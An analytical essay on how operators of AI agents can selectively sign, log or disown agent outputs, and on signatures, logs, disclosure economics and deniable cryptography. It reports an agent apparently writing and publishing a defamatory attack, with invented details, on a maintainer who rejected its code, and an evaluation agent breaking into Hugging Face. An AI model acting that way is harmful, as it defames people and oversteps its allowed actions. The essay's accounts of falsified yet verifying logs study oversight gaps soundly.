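# Selective Attestation of AI Agent Outputs: How Operators Can Disown What They Did Not Sign, and What Would Stop Them

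## What it means to attest an agent's output, and how choosing leaves room for denial

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step and the surrounding software carries it out, for example by sending an email, editing a file or publishing a web page. Attestation is evidence that ties one of those outputs to a source and that other people can check. It may be a digital signature, a log entry or a watermark in the text. Usually nobody obliges the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and controls its software, keys and logs) to attest everything, so the operator decides which outputs to attest. Selective attestation means that the party who may later be blamed for the outputs chooses to attest some and not others. That operator can vouch for the harmless outputs and disown the rest.

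### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands the change vouches for it. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw (free software for operating an AI agent on one's own computer), proposed a change, and Shambaugh closed the request under that rule. On 11 February the agent published a 1,100-word attack on Shambaugh by name. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the agent searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, attributed the rejection to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact.

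Nobody claimed the agent. *Incident 1373* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, still lists an "unknown deployer" and an unknown language model. Shambaugh asked the operator to get in touch, anonymously if they liked, and to prove ownership by sending a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This is a sound test of who controls an account, but it depended on the operator choosing to take it, and the operator had the most reason not to.

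Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. They wrote that the agent was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They said it ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they had switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything it did. They said they had sent the agent replies of five to ten words, had not ordered the attack, and had not read it before it was posted. The statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, also says "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", but it reverses the meaning of the most important sentence in the statement, and there is no log that anyone could use to correct it.

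Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the piece without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack or saw it coming and approved, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. Shambaugh's evidence for autonomy included activity data from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the attack came eight hours in. The agent's long posts also came faster than a person could have researched them, and the operator's own prose has spelling mistakes and a different voice.

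However, the operator could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours, could upload to the same blog, and may have made up the whole account, including the file said to define the agent's personality. The 5% rests partly on a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social site for agents. These odds are the target's own estimate, and a reader who weighs an anonymous half-apology differently could easily arrive at 50% and 45%.

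A record of what passed between the operator and the agent before the post appeared would have settled it. GitHub had only the account's actions on GitHub, and the instructions were on the operator's machine. The model providers presumably held parts of them too, since a model has to receive an instruction to act on it, but no provider had enough to see the whole attack. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe this as a general gap in which victims can't see the account behind the harm, and the company hosting the model can see the account but not the harm. They cite the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by an agent from an OpenAI evaluation. Hugging Face was investigating an attack and OpenAI was investigating odd behaviour in a test, and nobody knew whose agent it was until the two inquiries were connected. No such connection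 was made in the Rathbun case. If the operator had been running an open model at home that night, there would have been no model provider with records to connect to the harm.

### Signatures, log entries and watermarks

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer computes a digest of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the message does) and signs the digest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. According to the US standards agency NIST (2009), a successful check establishes that the message has not changed since the signer computed the digest and that the signer had control of the private key. NIST does not list whether a person read the message first. An agent's private key normally sits somewhere the operator controls, so the operator can have software sign each output automatically or can leave the key unused.

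The asymmetry between the two keys makes a signature useful in a dispute, because people can check a signature without being able to make one. Sender and recipient can also authenticate messages with a single shared key, but this convinces only the recipient. IEEE's *Non-repudiation*, an explainer from the engineering association, points out that the recipient holds the same key and could have forged the message. Deniable cryptography uses this property for people who want to convince their correspondent and no one else.

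A log entry is a record that the agent did something, ideally with enough detail to reconstruct what. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build agents that can log their inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. It leaves the configuration of that logging to deployers, who have something to lose. An entry may also have too little detail to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the case of a database call logged without the query or the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the action from the log. The email equivalent would be an entry reading "message sent, 14:02", with no recipient or text.

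A log can be kept without a signing key. If it is signed, its value as evidence depends on who signs it, which is ordinarily the operator or software the operator controls. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, built a tool called K-Veritas in which an outside service holds the private key and signs digests of the session without seeing its contents. This arrangement is rare. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent, and found no such record in any of them.

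A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated content that a detector with the right key can find. Whoever runs the model adds it during generation, so the key normally belongs to the model provider. The operator therefore cannot remove a provider's watermark from one email and leave it on the next nine by declining to sign the first. The operator can, however, choose a model without a watermark, or rotate between providers as Rathbun's operator did.

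### Non-repudiation, integrity and completeness

Non-repudiation is the property that a party cannot credibly deny an action it took. NIST's glossary defines it as "protection against an individual falsely denying having performed a particular action". NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* makes the weaker claim that a signer "cannot easily repudiate" a signature. The qualification is warranted because keys can be lost or stolen.

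A signed, tamper-evident log shows that nobody has altered its entries since they were written (integrity). It doesn't show that every action that should have an entry has one (completeness), so it doesn't provide non-repudiation for everything an agent does, though sellers of audit tools often present it that way. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with a constructed case in which a firm gives an auditor its agent's log. The log is signed and hash-chained (each entry contains a digest of the one before, so later edits show), and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing mail must pass through, lists four.

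Integrity also doesn't make the surviving entries true. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by a coding agent's software, then made the software falsify that record as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced, but the chain verified in all 28.

Keita and Homan define most exactly what non-repudiation would require of an agent. Someone first designates which actions need an entry in the record, such as tool calls, file writes or messages. A checker must then be able to detect if any party, including the operator, later denies that a designated action happened or which agent did it, misstates its inputs or outputs, or changes its place in the order of events. The record is complete by construction if no designated action can take effect before its entry exists.

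Whether a log counts as complete depends on the designation of what it must include. If the designation covers "every email that leaves the account", an unlogged email is a violation. But if it covers only "every email the operator has approved", the log can omit the worst email the agent sent and still be complete. K-Veritas deals with this by having the outside service sign the designation at the start of the session, before anyone knows which action will be embarrassing.

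### Ten emails, nine signatures

Suppose an agent sends ten emails in a day for a small firm, and its operator signs nine of them. The unsigned email falsely tells a client that a named accountant lost her last job for stealing. The accountant gets a copy and complains. The nine signatures all verify, but they establish nothing about the unsigned email, so the operator has room to deny that the agent sent it.

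The denial "That was not my agent" works when no evidence connects the email to the agent. In Zhao's case the fourth email came from the agent's account, but a person may have used the same account, so establishing who sent it takes another record, such as the gateway's log of which program connected. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), an account of a national identity scheme for agents in China, divides accountability into a link from the action to the agent and a link from the agent to a person. The accountant may be able to prove the link from agent to firm with a contract, a registration and an invoice, but without the link from email to agent, those documents don't connect the email to the firm.

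An operator can say, as Rathbun's did, "My agent did it, but I did not direct it." The operator then concedes authorship, and the missing evidence is the record of what they told the agent, meaning the prompts, the standing instructions, and any approval. Signing the tenth email would not have ruled out this reply, because software can sign ten emails without anyone reading them. An approval record would help somewhat. Another of Zhao's emails carries a confirmation that the agent's own chat interface logged under an employee's name, but this shows only that the interface logged a confirmation. Even complete records would not show what the employee understood or intended. Whether lack of direction should excuse anyone is a legal question, and some would say it never should.

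An operator can also claim that the record was lost. This holds up only if the entry is gone and nobody else has a copy. Zhao gives a version of this excuse in which the log of approvals for the relevant hour disappeared during a storage migration. Zhao argues that an auditor would be wrong to infer from this that no approval existed, because the absence "is in the record and may not be in the world". The excuse is plausible because records are often incomplete by accident. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, and in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model, the saved record lacked tool calls that the model had made. Nobody had tampered with the files, and each looked orderly and complete. If an operator deliberately deleted a line, the gap would be hard to distinguish from these accidental ones.

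An operator can say "someone forged it" only when the output lacks a signature that required the operator's key. Without one, anyone could have typed the text and put the firm's name under it. Protection against this sort of framing is one of the better reasons to sign. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* points out that nobody can pin an action on an innocent person whose agent never signed it. This works as intended if the agent signs everything, but an operator who signs nine emails out of ten can get the same protection for the tenth by withholding the signature. The operator can then tell the accountant that the firm signs its emails, so her unsigned one must be fake, and the nine genuine signatures support that denial. If the tenth had been signed too, the operator would have had to claim that someone stole the key, which is harder to defend and raises questions about the other nine.

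An operator can deny that an agent is theirs, then switch to denying that they directed it if the model provider's logs link them to the agent.

The timing of the signature also matters, because an operator who signs at the end of the month can wait to see which emails draw complaints, while one who signs at the moment of sending has to guess which will cause trouble. Keita and Homan describe a similar problem in science, where a researcher runs an experiment many times and submits a genuine attestation of only the best run. They propose that the outside service register each run as it ends, including failures, so that the final record shows how many runs there were and how many the researcher kept. The record would still omit runs made where the service was not monitoring.

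### When the agent writes its own log

The tenth email can also be missing from the record without a person having chosen to leave it out. If the agent keeps its own log and made no entry, the operator may sincerely not know the email exists. Keita and Homan explicitly rule out this arrangement. Instructing an agent to log itself does not guarantee a complete record, because a bug or a compromised operator can let an action through without logging it.

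The case of the agent MJ Rathbun came close to testing this. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so that they "could just read what it was doing" instead of getting messages. The blog that carried the attack was therefore the nearest thing the operator had to an activity report, but it was a poor record. When the agent published its own configuration, its copy of the personality file lacked the last several lines of the version that Shambaugh received from the operator. That file told the agent to inform the user of any edits to it, yet the operator could not say when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. One comment from the agent's account attributed some guidance to its operator but also said that the agent had deployed itself and written the guidance itself. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against giving it much weight.

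In most deployed systems, the record is written by the harness, the ordinary software that passes messages between the model and the outside world. The operator installs and configures the harness, so an outsider who finds an entry missing cannot tell whether the operator chose to leave it out or the harness failed to record it. Zhao's formal model does not distinguish these cases, and treats the agent and the team running it as a single audited party that may leave things out. The difference matters little to the accountant, but it matters to anyone designing a remedy, because in the first case the operator withheld evidence and in the second the operator never had it.

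### Five positions on what to do

Some would leave attestation voluntary, so that operators sign what they choose and each relying party, meaning whoever must decide whether to accept an output, draws its own conclusions from what is unsigned. Others think some outputs should stay deniable, and that a world with permanent proof of origin for every machine-written sentence would be worse than one with gaps. A stricter camp would require operators to log every action their agents take. Others would have a second party keep the record instead of the operator, such as a mail gateway or a model provider that records what passes through it. The last position is that operators should be responsible for what their agents do, whether or not the operators signed it.

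## The case for leaving attestation voluntary

People who would leave attestation voluntary expect honest operators to sign anyway, because signing helps their agents gain trust and protects the operators from blame for things they didn't do. Once most honest operators sign, people will trust the rest less, because an unsigned output will look like one its operator wants to disown. On this view, a law requiring signatures would add costs and expose few operators who hadn't already drawn suspicion by not signing.

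Much of the existing infrastructure is opt-in. C2PA is the industry coalition behind Content Credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes the goal as "global, opt-in, adoption". In January 2025 the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials* urged organisations to start preparing without waiting for the standards to mature.

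The nearest equivalent for agents is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard under which an agent signs each request it sends to a website. The operator publishes a public key and registers it with Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare checks that it knows the key, that the signature has not expired and that it matches the request. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) gives the rationale that "well-intentioned bot owners want a clear way to identify their bots". Operators who sign get faster approval, and their agents skip the tests that Cloudflare uses to catch bots. Browserbase, which runs web browsers for other companies' agents, supports the standard as a way to "assert the good intentions" of those agents, although a signature can show only who operates them. Fingerprint's *Web Bot Auth* lists Amazon's cloud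 division and Akamai among the platforms that support the standard, and OpenAI among the operators that sign.

Building an opt-in system is not the same as opposing a compulsory one. The argument that compulsion is unnecessary comes from economics.

### Why only the worst should stay silent

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller who knows a product's quality can gain by withholding it. Suppose a seller has a closed box containing between zero and 100 apples. The seller cannot lie about the number but can leave the label blank, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples.

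If every box of apples were unlabelled, buyers would pay for an average box. A seller with a full box of 100 would gain by labelling it. Buyers would then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 would gain by labelling too. The same reasoning applies at 98, 97 and so on, until only the seller with an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, and buyers can treat any unlabelled box as empty. Economists call this process unravelling. Buyers also read a vague label such as "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

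Voluntary disclosure can spread quickly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing theirs. The average of those still silent then falls to 2.45, which leads more students to reveal their grades, and each round halves the gap between the silent students' average and 2.0.

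Grossman's result holds even for a monopolist selling once to strangers. This suits agents, since a person who gets an email from one has often never dealt with it before. Grossman concluded that if disclosure is costless, "there is no role for government intervention to encourage disclosure". He also thought a mandate could do harm, because if the law requires sellers to disclose every material fact, buyers can sue over any omission, so sellers include so much detail that the disclosures stop revealing quality. Operators might do the same with agent logs. But Grossman wrote that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to view the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

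Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may withhold any of them but may not misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to hear only some of the facts. The salesman then shares the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shared. By this logic, a client who knows that an agent sent ten emails and that its operator signed nine should assume the unsigned email is the worst of the ten.

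This depends on the operator knowing which email is bad before deciding whether to sign. Supporters of voluntary signing would be equally happy with software that signs everything on sending, because the accountant would then have her evidence.

Grossman had a separate answer, a warranty, for cases where quality is too expensive to describe or check. If a seller offers less than full cover, buyers have reason to suspect that the product will fail. An operator could similarly promise to compensate anyone harmed by a message from its agent's address, signed or not, and clients could draw conclusions about operators who refused. Grossman was surprised that sellers did not use warranties more often.

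### Operators with nothing to disclose

Unravelling requires the audience to be sure that the silent party has something to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, as Smith sets it out, some managers have no news and cannot prove it. Investors can't tell them apart from managers who are hiding bad news, so they value a silent company somewhere between what it would be worth in each case. Managers with bad news keep quiet because that price is higher than the one they would get by disclosing it.

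Smith derives the cut-off below which informed managers stay silent. Let u be the share with no news, μ the average value of the news, and F(t) the chance that a piece of news is worth t or less. At the cut-off T, a manager does equally well by disclosing or by staying silent, which works out as:

u(μ − T) = (1 − u) × ∫F(t)dt, integrated from the lowest possible value up to T.

If half the students have no transcript and cannot prove it, the cut-off is 2.83, and 41% of the students who do have transcripts hide them. If a tenth have none, 24% of the others hide theirs. Even if one student in a hundred has none, 9% of the others still hide theirs.

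Many operators may be in the position of the student with no transcript. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) relays a finding that 68% of organisations cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in their logs. The figure comes from a compilation of vendor-sponsored surveys, so it is only a rough guide. Still, a firm that can't tell the two apart could honestly say it doesn't know whether its agent sent the tenth email, and a firm that does know could lie and say the same.

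Sometimes the pretence is exposed later. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that if investors learn bad news from another source, managers may then release information showing that things are less bad than feared. This reveals that they had been withholding it. If the accountant produces the email and the firm responds with a log entry that makes things look less bad, she learns that the firm had a log all along.

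Disclosure costs also keep honest people silent. In Smith's version of the costly case, a cost worth a tenth of a grade point keeps every student below 2.2 silent. Signing has costs too, since a maker that wants its product on C2PA's list of conforming products has to enter a legal agreement and provide evidence that the product meets the requirements. Admitting to the use of AI may also be costly. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators whose viewers discount content labelled as AI-generated, and finds disclosure optimal only in a middle range where AI content is valuable but not dominant. Labelling is compulsory in that model, however, so the discount is a problem for mandates as well.

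### How much a missing signature reveals

Signing is a yes-or-no choice, so a simpler calculation is enough to show how much an unsigned output should worry anyone. Let p be the share of outputs that are harmful, and assume that operators never sign those. Let q be the share of harmless outputs that go unsigned for innocent reasons, such as a missing key or an email program that doesn't support signing. The chance that an unsigned output is harmful is:

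p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The fraction is the number of harmful outputs, all of them unsigned, divided by the total number of unsigned outputs. If 2% of outputs are harmful, 10,000 outputs include 200 harmful and 9,800 harmless ones.

| Harmless outputs left unsigned (q) | Unsigned and harmless | Unsigned and harmful | Chance that an unsigned output is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |
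| 10% | 980 | 200 | 17% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 200 | 3.9% |
| 97.7% | 9,575 | 200 | 2.05% |

A missing signature is a serious warning in the top row, but in the bottom row it raises the estimated probability that the output is harmful only from 2% to 2.05%. An unsigned output is more likely harmful than not only if honest omissions are rarer than harmful outputs, which here means a q of about 2% or less.

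The 97.7% comes from Arkose Labs, which sells tools for sorting automated web traffic. Stojan reports that this share of the agent sessions the company classed as legitimate in the third quarter of 2026 carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose Labs itself says that fewer than 3% carried a verified signature. This is a vendor's count of website sessions, not of emails, and the table uses it only for illustration. The company also classed only 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. If all the others were harmful and unsigned, a missing signature would raise the chance of harm from 22.6% to 23.0%, so the argument still fails at a higher rate of harm.

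Arkose Labs' *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue* (2026) calls the innocent silent agents "Non-Disclosing Good Agents", and its examples include Claude's computer use and ChatGPT's agent mode. This seems to conflict with Fingerprint's statement that OpenAI signs its requests. Perhaps OpenAI signs for only some products, or one of the two vendors has outdated information. Either way, the exact figure deserves little weight, but q would have to be far below 97.7% to change the conclusion.

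Because so many people have innocent reasons not to sign, a voluntary scheme can't treat a missing signature as evidence of wrongdoing, and the leading schemes don't. Under C2PA, a file's history may have gaps, and people can still trust the file based on its most recent signer. When a request fails its signature check, Cloudflare falls back on its older ways of identifying bots. Even so, the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against content. Supporters of voluntary signing need that effect, but it also affects people who had good reasons not to sign.

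A partial disclosure can even lead readers to trust a post more than they should. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of how people credit AI-generated posts, describes how an uploader could admit to removing a small object from a picture while hiding that AI generated the whole picture. Milgrom's buyer would see through this, but experiments would need to test whether real readers are that suspicious.

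### Knowing who is silent

In Grossman's example, buyers can see whose box has the blank label, but an unsigned output may have no known source. When the attack on Scott Shambaugh appeared, any of the people running OpenClaw could have been behind it, so even readers who were certain the post was harmful had no reason to think worse of one operator than another. Signing other outputs would not have cleared anyone either, because an operator can sign everything one agent does and run a second agent that signs nothing.

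I think this damages the voluntary case more than the innocent non-signers do.

 More signing would bring q down, but it would not put a name to an anonymous post.

Milgrom explicitly made a related assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping it by making the number of facts random and impossible to verify, but didn't explore that case. Anyone who sees nine validly signed emails and doesn't know that the agent sent a tenth is in that situation. Nothing seems to be missing, so they can't infer anything from the omission.

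The accountant is better placed because she has the tenth email, which carries the firm's name. But as honest omissions become rarer, a growing share of the unsigned emails under that name are either fakes or emails the firm chose not to sign. The formula can't distinguish between the two, so she still has to rule out forgery some other way.

### From optional to expected

Supporters can reply that today's figures come from an early stage. Cloudflare plans to tighten its requirements as the system matures, which would leave fewer chances to fall back on weaker checks. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, operators of "well-behaved and transparent applications" that use signed agents can also go on to qualify those applications for the company's list of verified bots.

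Keita and Homan set out a fuller timetable for attesting scientific results. Conferences would first make attestation optional and give a visible badge to papers that include it. They would then expect it, with a line on the review form noting its absence, and finally require it. Keita and Homan estimate that this would take three to eight years. Their goal is a requirement, and they concede that their protocol works only if conferences require attestation or strongly encourage it. But a defender of voluntary attestation could adopt the first two stages and stop there.

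The second stage would also make it possible to tell who has not attested, at least for conferences, because every paper has named authors. A company could do the same by requiring its suppliers to declare their agents and noting which of them leave messages unsigned. Nobody could do this for an anonymous blog.

Suspicion alone would do little to start adoption. In the table, when the share of harmless outputs left unsigned falls from 97.7% to 50%, the chance that an unsigned output is harmful rises only from 2.05% to 3.9%, so an operator who still refuses to sign has little to fear. Early adoption therefore depends on direct rewards like Cloudflare's faster approval, or on websites refusing unsigned requests. Those incentives work on operators whose agents need access to someone else's site, but they give an operator no reason to sign a defamatory post on the agent's own blog.

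## The case for keeping some outputs deniable

Defenders of voluntary attestation generally hope that operators will end up signing nearly everything. Some cryptographers would regret that, because they think permanent proof of who said what harms people who have done nothing wrong. Since the 1990s they have designed systems in which a recipient can be sure who is speaking but cannot prove it to anyone else. Their argument is about people talking to each other, and whether it also applies to an operator who signs nine emails but not the tenth depends on how those systems work.

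### What a signature does to a private conversation

*Off-the-Record Communication, or, Why Not To Use PGP* (Borisov, Goldberg and Brewer, 2004) starts with two people, Alice and Bob, talking in a room. If Bob later repeats what Alice told him, the only evidence is his word. Online, a careful Alice would use PGP, a program that encrypts her messages so that only Bob can read them and signs them so that Bob knows they are hers. An eavesdropper, Eve, stores the encrypted messages and later gets Bob's private key through a burglary, spyware or a subpoena. Eve can then read years of Alice's messages, and the signatures prove to anyone that Alice wrote them.

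Alice signed her message to prove to Bob that she wrote it, but her signature proved it to anyone who obtained the message, even if Bob didn't betray her. Borisov and colleagues think people who understand this risk will censor themselves, because the burden of non-repudiation "will limit what Alice may be comfortable with saying". The risk grows as governments give digital signatures legal force. But Alice can't solve the problem by leaving her messages unsigned, because then Bob has no proof that they came from her.

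Van Gundy and Chen worked on the same problem for group conversations. They list whistleblowers, informants, political dissidents and journalists among the people who most need to be able to deny a conversation. None of these writers objects to all signatures. Borisov and colleagues think signatures suit contracts, but object to them as the default for casual talk.

### Convincing one person and nobody else

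A message authentication code, or MAC, gives Alice what she wants. She and Bob first agree on a secret key k. Alice computes a short tag t = MAC(k, m) from the key and her message m, then sends Bob the message and the tag. Bob computes the tag himself. If the two tags match, someone who knew the key must have made the one he received. Only Alice and Bob know the key, and Bob knows he didn't make that tag, so Alice did.

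Suppose Bob then shows everything to Charlie, including the key. Charlie can confirm that the tag fits the message, but he can't tell whether Bob invented the message and computed the tag himself. The sender's signature would have convinced Charlie, because Bob couldn't have made it.

Strangers who share no key can use deniable authentication, which replaces the signature with a short exchange between sender and recipient. *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (Dwork, Naor and Sahai, 1998) proposed efficient methods for this, and *New Approaches for Deniable Authentication* (Di Raimondo and Gennaro, 2009) describes the basic version. Bob picks a random key, encrypts it with Alice's public key and sends it to her. Alice decrypts it and uses it to compute a message authentication code on her message. Bob knows the message came from Alice because only she could have decrypted the key. He can't prove this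 to Charlie, a third party, because he chose the key and could have produced both sides of the exchange himself.

*Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes a way for Alice to choose who will be convinced by her proof. For example, to convince only Bob that a signature is valid, she proves the statement "either this signature is valid, or I am Bob". Bob knows that he didn't make the proof, so he concludes that the signature is valid. An outsider, Cindy, can't tell whether the signature is valid, because Bob could have made the same proof even if it weren't.

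The method relies on a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Bob sends Alice a challenge, Alice seals her answer, Bob shows that he built the challenge honestly, and only then does Alice open the envelope. Bob's public key is y = gˣ mod p, where x is his secret key and g and p are public numbers. To seal an answer w, Alice picks a random number r and sends:

c = gʷ · yʳ mod p

Alice cannot later open this envelope to show a different answer, but Bob could, because he knows x. For any other answer w′, he computes r′ = r + (w − w′)/x modulo the order of g, which gives the same c. He could therefore fake the record of a successful proof of something false, and because Cindy knows this, a genuine record doesn't convince her.

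Alice's deniability depends on Bob's being able to forge, so it fails if Bob can persuade Cindy that he doesn't know his own secret key, for instance by showing that he made the public key some other way. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest having Bob prove to Alice that he knows the secret key before she proves anything to him.

Off-the-Record messaging, which Borisov and colleagues built for instant messages, takes this further. Alice and Bob sign only the opening values from which they derive a shared secret, so the signatures show who set up the conversation but not what they said. They authenticate the messages themselves with MACs, and they keep replacing their encryption keys and deleting the old ones. Once Alice knows that Bob has received a batch of messages, she publishes the MAC key for that batch. Bob has already checked those messages and no longer needs the key. Anyone who has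 the published key can make a valid tag for a message, so the tags on the old messages no longer prove that Alice or Bob wrote them.

### Claiming a message later, or disowning it

Off-the-Record messaging needs a reply from Bob before Alice can send the first message, which is awkward for email. Borisov and colleagues suggest using a ring signature for email instead. In *How to Leak a Secret*, Rivest, Shamir and Tauman (2006) describe a signature that shows someone in a set of people signed, without revealing who. The signer picks any set that includes the signer, and needs the others' public keys but not their consent. If the set is Alice and Bob, Bob knows the message came from Alice, but he could have made the signature himself. Alice gets slightly less privacy than with a MAC, since Eve could still prove that one of the two wrote the message.

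Park and Sealfon (2019), in *It wasn't me! Repudiability and (Un)claimability of Ring Signatures*, asked what the members of such a set can prove afterwards. In a repudiable scheme, any member who didn't sign can prove it. In their example, a troublemaker, Eve, publishes a confession to money laundering signed "Alice or Eve or Alice's campaign chairman", and Alice, who is running for president, wants to clear her name. In a claimable scheme, the signer can later prove that they signed, as a whistleblower might want to once the company has reformed.

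Claimable signatures are the closest formal counterpart to selective attestation. Suppose an agent puts a ring signature on all ten emails in the name of five firms, including its operator's. The operator can later claim the nine harmless emails and say nothing about the tenth. But if the scheme is also repudiable, the other four firms can each prove that they didn't sign the tenth, which leaves only the operator. The operator can't do the same, because Park and Sealfon's definition doesn't let signers repudiate their own signatures. Park and Sealfon show that a single scheme can be both claimable and repudiable.

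A repudiation of this kind is proof of innocence. The operator's denial of the unsigned tenth email proves nothing.

In a private conversation where only Alice or Bob could have signed a message, Bob could prove that Alice signed it by proving that he didn't. A system meant to protect Alice therefore has to stop Bob from repudiating messages. Park and Sealfon also build an unclaimable scheme, in which even the signer cannot prove that they signed. This protects people whom an employer or government might force to confess or to clear themselves.

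Di Raimondo and Gennaro ask for something similar, which they call forward deniability. In their example, Alice and Bob use deniable authentication to arrange a drug deal, and the police seize Bob's computer. Bob says the messages on it are fakes. Alice, offered a lighter sentence, produces a secret that shows they are real. With forward deniability, a sender who followed the protocol honestly has no such secret. The same property would stop a voter from selling her vote, because she could not prove how she had voted.

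If nine proofs of what an agent wrote would help its operator and one would hurt it, an operator using a forward-deniable system would have to give up all ten. If a client later disputed a price the agent had quoted by email, the operator couldn't prove what the email said. Selective attestation is meant to let the operator keep the nine useful proofs without the damaging one.

### Proof that nobody asked for

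Much ordinary email already carries a signature that its author never chose to add. Under the DKIM standard, the sending mail server signs each outgoing message with a key belonging to its domain, the part of the address after the @. The receiving server looks up the matching public key and checks the signature, which helps catch spam and forged addresses. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) explains that a valid signature shows that the domain's server sent the message, but not which person did. The recipient can't check whether the domain asked the sender for a password.

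In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green (2019) object that DKIM, an anti-spam measure, lets any thief prove that stolen email is real, which makes the email more useful for blackmail and worth more to a buyer. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails from the Democratic National Committee and other US political operatives. The senders had not meant to authenticate them, but outsiders could verify many of them from DKIM signatures added by Google's mail server. In some cases the signatures contradicted party officials who had disowned the emails. Specter and colleagues don't take a side on whether the leak did good.

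If the firm uses a large mail provider, the tenth email probably has a DKIM signature even though the operator withheld its own signature. The accountant could then show that the firm's domain had sent those words, and the operator could no longer call the email an outsider's forgery. She still wouldn't know whether the agent or an employee had sent it. An operator that runs its own mail server could switch DKIM off.

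Specter and colleagues propose letting the signatures expire. Under their KeyForge system, a mail server publishes its secret signing keys after a set delay, longer than the slowest delivery. Until then, a signature works against spam as it does now. Afterwards, anyone can use the published keys to forge one, so the signature on an old email no longer proves that the email is authentic. Replacing the server's public key each time would be impractical, because administrators update public key records by hand and other servers keep outdated copies. KeyForge therefore uses one long-lived public key with a series of short-lived secret keys.

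The delay doesn't protect against a thief who watches a mailbox live and publishes each email as it arrives. To handle this case, KeyForge has mail servers accept "forge requests", which let account holders request validly signed emails to themselves with any content they like. An email published by someone with access to the mailbox could therefore be a fake they requested.

Specter and colleagues also sketch an alternative, TimeForge, which extends Jakobsson's "or I am Bob". It replaces the signature on a message m sent at time t with a proof of:

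S(m) or R(m) or T(t + Δ)

S(m) means the prover knows the sender's signature on the message, R(m) means the prover knows the recipient's, and T(t + Δ) means the prover has an official timestamp from after the delay Δ. When the email arrives, the recipient knows they didn't sign it and that no such timestamp exists yet, so the sender must have signed. Once the delay has passed, anyone can get a timestamp and produce the same proof.

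If every mail server used KeyForge, the accountant would lose her evidence, because a week after the email its signature would prove nothing. Having a notary record the signature on the first day wouldn't help much, since whoever controlled the client's mailbox could have requested the defamatory text. The firm would also lose its proof of the other nine emails.

### People who act through agents

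Delegating to an agent strengthens the privacy argument in one respect. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) points out that an agent's requests can reveal what a person was trying to do, under what constraints, and which decisions they were willing to hand over. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, but an agent's instructions might show that they needed a cheap flight that would accommodate a medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

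Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities. She accepts that agents sometimes need to be identified, and thinks perhaps the most compelling reason is to determine who is liable when something goes wrong. But a service may need to know only that an agent is authorized to do something, and it can often check this without learning who authorized it.

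Deniable authentication would do little about Flanagan's concern. It stops Bob from proving to others what Alice said, but Bob still knows it himself. An airline that recognised an agent could profile its owner (the person it acts for) and set prices accordingly without proving anything to a third party. Protecting the owner means giving the airline less information, for example by using a different identifier for each service.

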